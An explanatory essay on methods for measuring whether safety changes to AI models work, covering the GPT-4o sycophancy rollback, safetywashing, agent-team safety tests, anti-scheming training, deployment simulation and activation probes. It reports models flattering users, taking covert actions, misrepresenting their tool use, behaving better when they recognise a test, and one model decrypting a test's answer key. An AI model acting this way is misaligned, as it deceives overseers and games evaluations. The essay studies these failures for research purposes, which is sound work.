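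Researchers often skip the extra runs because training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in models, says comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason, and uses three. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about language ability and not safety, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. Since a developer can hardly train its largest model ten times, it might train ten small ones instead, but this changes the target effect, and the developer has to assume that the safety change would affect the large model in the same way.

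The right unit of analysis depends on the research question, a point that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes about studies of models in general. If the company only wants to know whether the retrained model it is about to release is better than the current one, it needs just those two models, and the test questions are the units. If it wants to know whether this kind of retraining works, so that it can use the method again next year, it needs several retraining runs. A paper that recommends a training method is claiming that the method works, even if its evidence comes from comparing just two models.

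Output filters are easier to test because the company can switch a filter on or off without retraining the model. It can run an A/B test, which assigns the filter at random on live traffic. It should randomise by user and not by conversation, since a user whose request the filter blocks may try again in a new conversation that has no filter.

Even a well-randomised training experiment may need a placebo, because further training can change a model regardless of what the examples contain. To check for this, Fraser and colleagues also trained one of their models on its own answers to the same instructions, so that it went through training with little new content. It ended up much less harmful than after training on answers written by people, so most of the damage came from the content. The seeds didn't undermine the main finding, because ordinary fine-tuning made the models more harmful than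 the originals in all four combinations.

### Updates and reversals

Developers sometimes change a model for everyone at once and then have to change it back. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

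An analyst could treat this as a natural experiment by sampling conversations from before, during and after the update and having someone who doesn't know the dates grade them for sycophancy. A rise on the 25th followed by a fall on the 29th would be more informative than a single change, because a rival explanation would have to account for both. Conversations with OpenAI's other models on the same days could show whether users' behaviour had changed, for instance because people had read complaints online and were trying to provoke flattery. The period between the full rollout and the edited prompt was only about two days, mostly a weekend, so the analyst should compare it with other weekends.

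The reversal can show the effect of the whole update, but not which part caused it. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspects that the ratings made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. To test that, it could train models with and without the new reward, using several random seeds for each. This experiment would isolate the reward's effect but rely on a test of sycophancy, so it would complement the reversal, which involves real users.

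OpenAI ran two kinds of test before the release, and both looked good. In the offline tests, the model answered prepared questions. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a training signal. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that measure. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, which it has since called the wrong decision.

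An analyst who compares the weeks before and after an update can also mistake drift for an effect of the update. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT through several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median category, the rate varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation, but an analyst who knew only the release dates would have attributed it to the new model or missed it.

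### Comparing released models

Outsiders usually can't train models or see the traffic, so they compare models that companies have already released. This is a controlled observational study, and its main confounder is general capability. Suppose each step up in capability raises a safety score by 4 points, and the companies using a new safety training method have models two steps more capable than everyone else's. If the new training does nothing, it will still appear to add 8 points.

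Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely models' scores on safety tests follow their capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the combined scores differed as much as possible between models. This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety and correlated the two rankings.

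The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test that many researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, about as closely as these two supposed measures of alignment correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measures nothing useful could also be unrelated to capability.

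Researchers can control for capability by comparing similarly capable models, but there are rarely enough of them. Many also come from the same company and were trained on similar data. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a significance test meant to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. Adjusting for capability can also remove part of a real effect. If rich companies train more capable models and also do more safety training, some of the correlation between capability and safety comes from the safety training.

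Another remedy is to design the test so that capability helps less. In 2025, Ren and colleagues introduced MASK, a test of honesty in which researchers establish what a model believes and then pressure it to say something else. A model that is wrong about the facts can still pass if it states its belief, so knowing more should give no direct advantage. But capability can still affect the result by helping a model recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, in families of open models, this ability increases with model size. If models behave better when they recognise a test, larger ones may look safer for that reason alone.

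### More models and more tasks

Researchers often respond to doubts about a result by running the same test on more models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did this thoroughly in testing whether a team of AI agents, all running on the same model, behaves less safely than one agent working alone. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

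Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. Teams of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than single agents, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. The gaps also varied in ten tasks where agents wrote consulting proposals.

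These are useful repetitions of one design. Anyone who had tested only Mythos Preview on the recommender would have concluded that teams are almost as safe as single agents. But all the tasks are artificial, and both programming tasks force a choice between safety and business goals that can't both be met. If agents treat such tasks differently from real work, testing more models on more tasks of the same kind won't reveal it. A study of records from companies that introduced agent teams at different dates would be a different design.

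The number of units again depends on the claim. Each run starts a new team, so 30 runs give 30 trials of whether teams do worse on that task with that model. For the claim that the gap doesn't shrink as models improve, the units are the models, and there are only five, all from one company.

The study's explanation for the gap also rests on weaker evidence than the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues think that agents in a team leave safety to one another. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the models, and the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. But they didn't randomise those behaviours, and the model that looked for them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In a better test, the researchers changed who was responsible by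 giving teams both a safety lead and a written safety specification. These teams were about as safe as single agents on the sepsis task.

### Evaluation awareness as a shared bias

Most of the studies above measure what a model does in a test, so a model's awareness that it is being tested could bias them all in the same direction, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the bias. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

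The bias is most troublesome when a safety change also affects how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model hides something from its overseers in 4% of the tests it recognises and 14% of those it doesn't. Before safety training, it recognises 20% of tests, so the overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 4\% + 0.8 \times 14\% = 12\%$$

Now suppose the only effect of the training is that the model recognises 80% of tests:

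$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 14\% = 6\%$$

The training seems to have halved the problem, but the rate is still 14% in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Training ten more models or writing a thousand more tests of the same kind would only confirm the 6% rate found in testing.

*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) describes a test of training meant to reduce scheming, which is pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about a set of written principles before acting. The models took covert actions less often after the training than before it.

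To see whether the model's awareness of being tested explained part of the fall in covert actions, the researchers edited its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They inserted or removed statements that it was being tested, then let the model continue. This is a small experiment of its own, because the situation stays the same and only the stated awareness changes. Heidari and colleagues report that statements about being tested lowered the rate of covert actions, so some of the measured improvement may have come from the model recognizing the tests.

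The experiment shows that awareness of being tested can lower the rate, but how much of the improvement is due to awareness also depends on how much more often the trained models recognised the tests. Stated awareness rose during reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and it rose a lot after training aimed only at capability. A new model could therefore look safer than its predecessor even if nobody had tried to make it safer.

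Other studies have found different effects of stated awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Aranguri and Bloom in which awareness made one open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. These studies used different models and tests, so their findings may all be correct. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that recognising a test and acting differently because of it are only weakly linked in open models. Researchers therefore probably need to measure the effect for each model and test.

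Editing the reasoning also can't deal with test awareness that a model never states. Deckenbach and colleagues, whom Heidari and colleagues cite, trained models on documents describing how researchers design evaluations. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

### Records of real use and tests made from them

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to look at what a model does when nobody is testing it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using a second model to grade each answer for misbehaviour. But such records exist only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. This study also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The grader relies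 partly on the written reasoning of the model it grades, so it could miss a deception that the reasoning doesn't mention.

Williams and colleagues also developed a test to run before release. They take a real conversation with the current model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. The rate of misbehaviour in these answers is their forecast for the new model. After release, they grade real conversations in the same way to check whether the forecast was right.

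The table shows how often GPT-5.2 could recognise, or wrote about, being tested. It compares real conversations, simulated ones and two kinds of traditional test. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

| Source | Separate copy of the model, when asked, called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered how overseers would judge it |
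|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first column shows only that the model could tell when asked, and the other two show what it wrote unprompted. On all three measures, the simulation was close to real use and far from the traditional tests.

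The forecasts were useful but not very accurate. Williams and colleagues compared them with predictions from OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases across several GPT-5 releases, both methods gave a prediction and the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would be the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

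The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own real conversations. Because the user messages were real, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools worked. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

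The simulation and the real records are not fully independent, because the same grader labels both. An error in how it identifies misbehaviour would appear in both, and the forecast would still seem accurate. Both can also miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

Researchers outside the company can't see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to detect a tenfold change in a common problem, but probably not a 20% improvement from a new round of safety training.

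### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also use an instrument called a probe to examine a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it processes text. To build one, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the prompts in each pair to get a direction, then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

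At its best layer, the probe separated real conversations from test questions better than chance in all six open models studied. A randomly chosen real conversation had more than a 70% chance of scoring as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question. (Picking the best layer somewhat overstates the result, and at several layers the probe did worse than chance.) But when the same models answered 1,000 test questions, a grader found no sign that the model had said it was being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. So if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test.

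The probe's score for a given question hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested, and for most of the models a random direction did about as well. The probe may partly detect the format or topic of test questions. Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the evaluation side, which made some models mention testing more often. This is better evidence that the direction is related to awareness than a correlation would be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If this works for other models, researchers could check whether a safety improvement persists when a model is less likely to recognise a test.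 But they would need access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable models.

Internal measurements can also change what a behavioural result seems to mean. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) combined them with two other designs to study sycophancy. When Meta replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3, it kept the same base model and changed only the later training. Sycophantic answers fell roughly tenfold, but the components of the model involved in both sycophancy and lying stayed almost the same. In an experiment on two smaller models, training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% of answers in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while a control group got sham training on neutral examples. After the training against sycophancy, a probe for sycophancy still detected lies about as well as before, within a margin set in advance.

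In both the natural experiment and the training experiment, behaviour changed while the internal pattern remained. The training may have suppressed the behaviour but left the tendency, which could return in unfamiliar situations. Or the pattern might simply represent the model's knowledge that a statement is false, which an honest model also needs. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could test the retrained models in situations very different from the training examples.

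### Combining the evidence before a release

Companies publish their safety tests of a new model in a system card. By 2026, system cards from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all covered evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues point out that the cards use different measures, some based on what a model represents internally and others on what it says or does. This makes it hard to compare models across companies. Using both kinds of measure in one report is an advantage, though, because they can fail for different reasons.

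OpenAI has started to combine methods for testing its internal coding agents, which can do damage before any public release. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with such agents. Letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code and past tool responses. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they reran GPT-5.4 this way, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in its real sessions, and they then made forecasts for GPT-5.5. The method could still miss a kind of misbehaviour that only a more capable agent would attempt, since the sessions all began with an older model.

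Sometimes researchers should conclude that a test can't answer their question. According to a 2026 Anthropic system card, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A safe model would be expected to behave well in those tests, but so would one that behaves well only when watched. Bad behaviour would have been more informative, because if awareness of being tested only ever improves behaviour, the model misbehaves at least as often in real use as in the test.

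Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues mention a test of web research in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find some answers legitimately, concluded that it was being evaluated, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Across 1,266 problems, it succeeded twice and failed in another 16 attempts. Recognising the test led the model to cheat, so the test could overstate how often it would misbehave in this way for an ordinary user. Researchers should read the model's reasoning in the runs where it recognised the test before treating the result as an upper or lower limit on misbehaviour.
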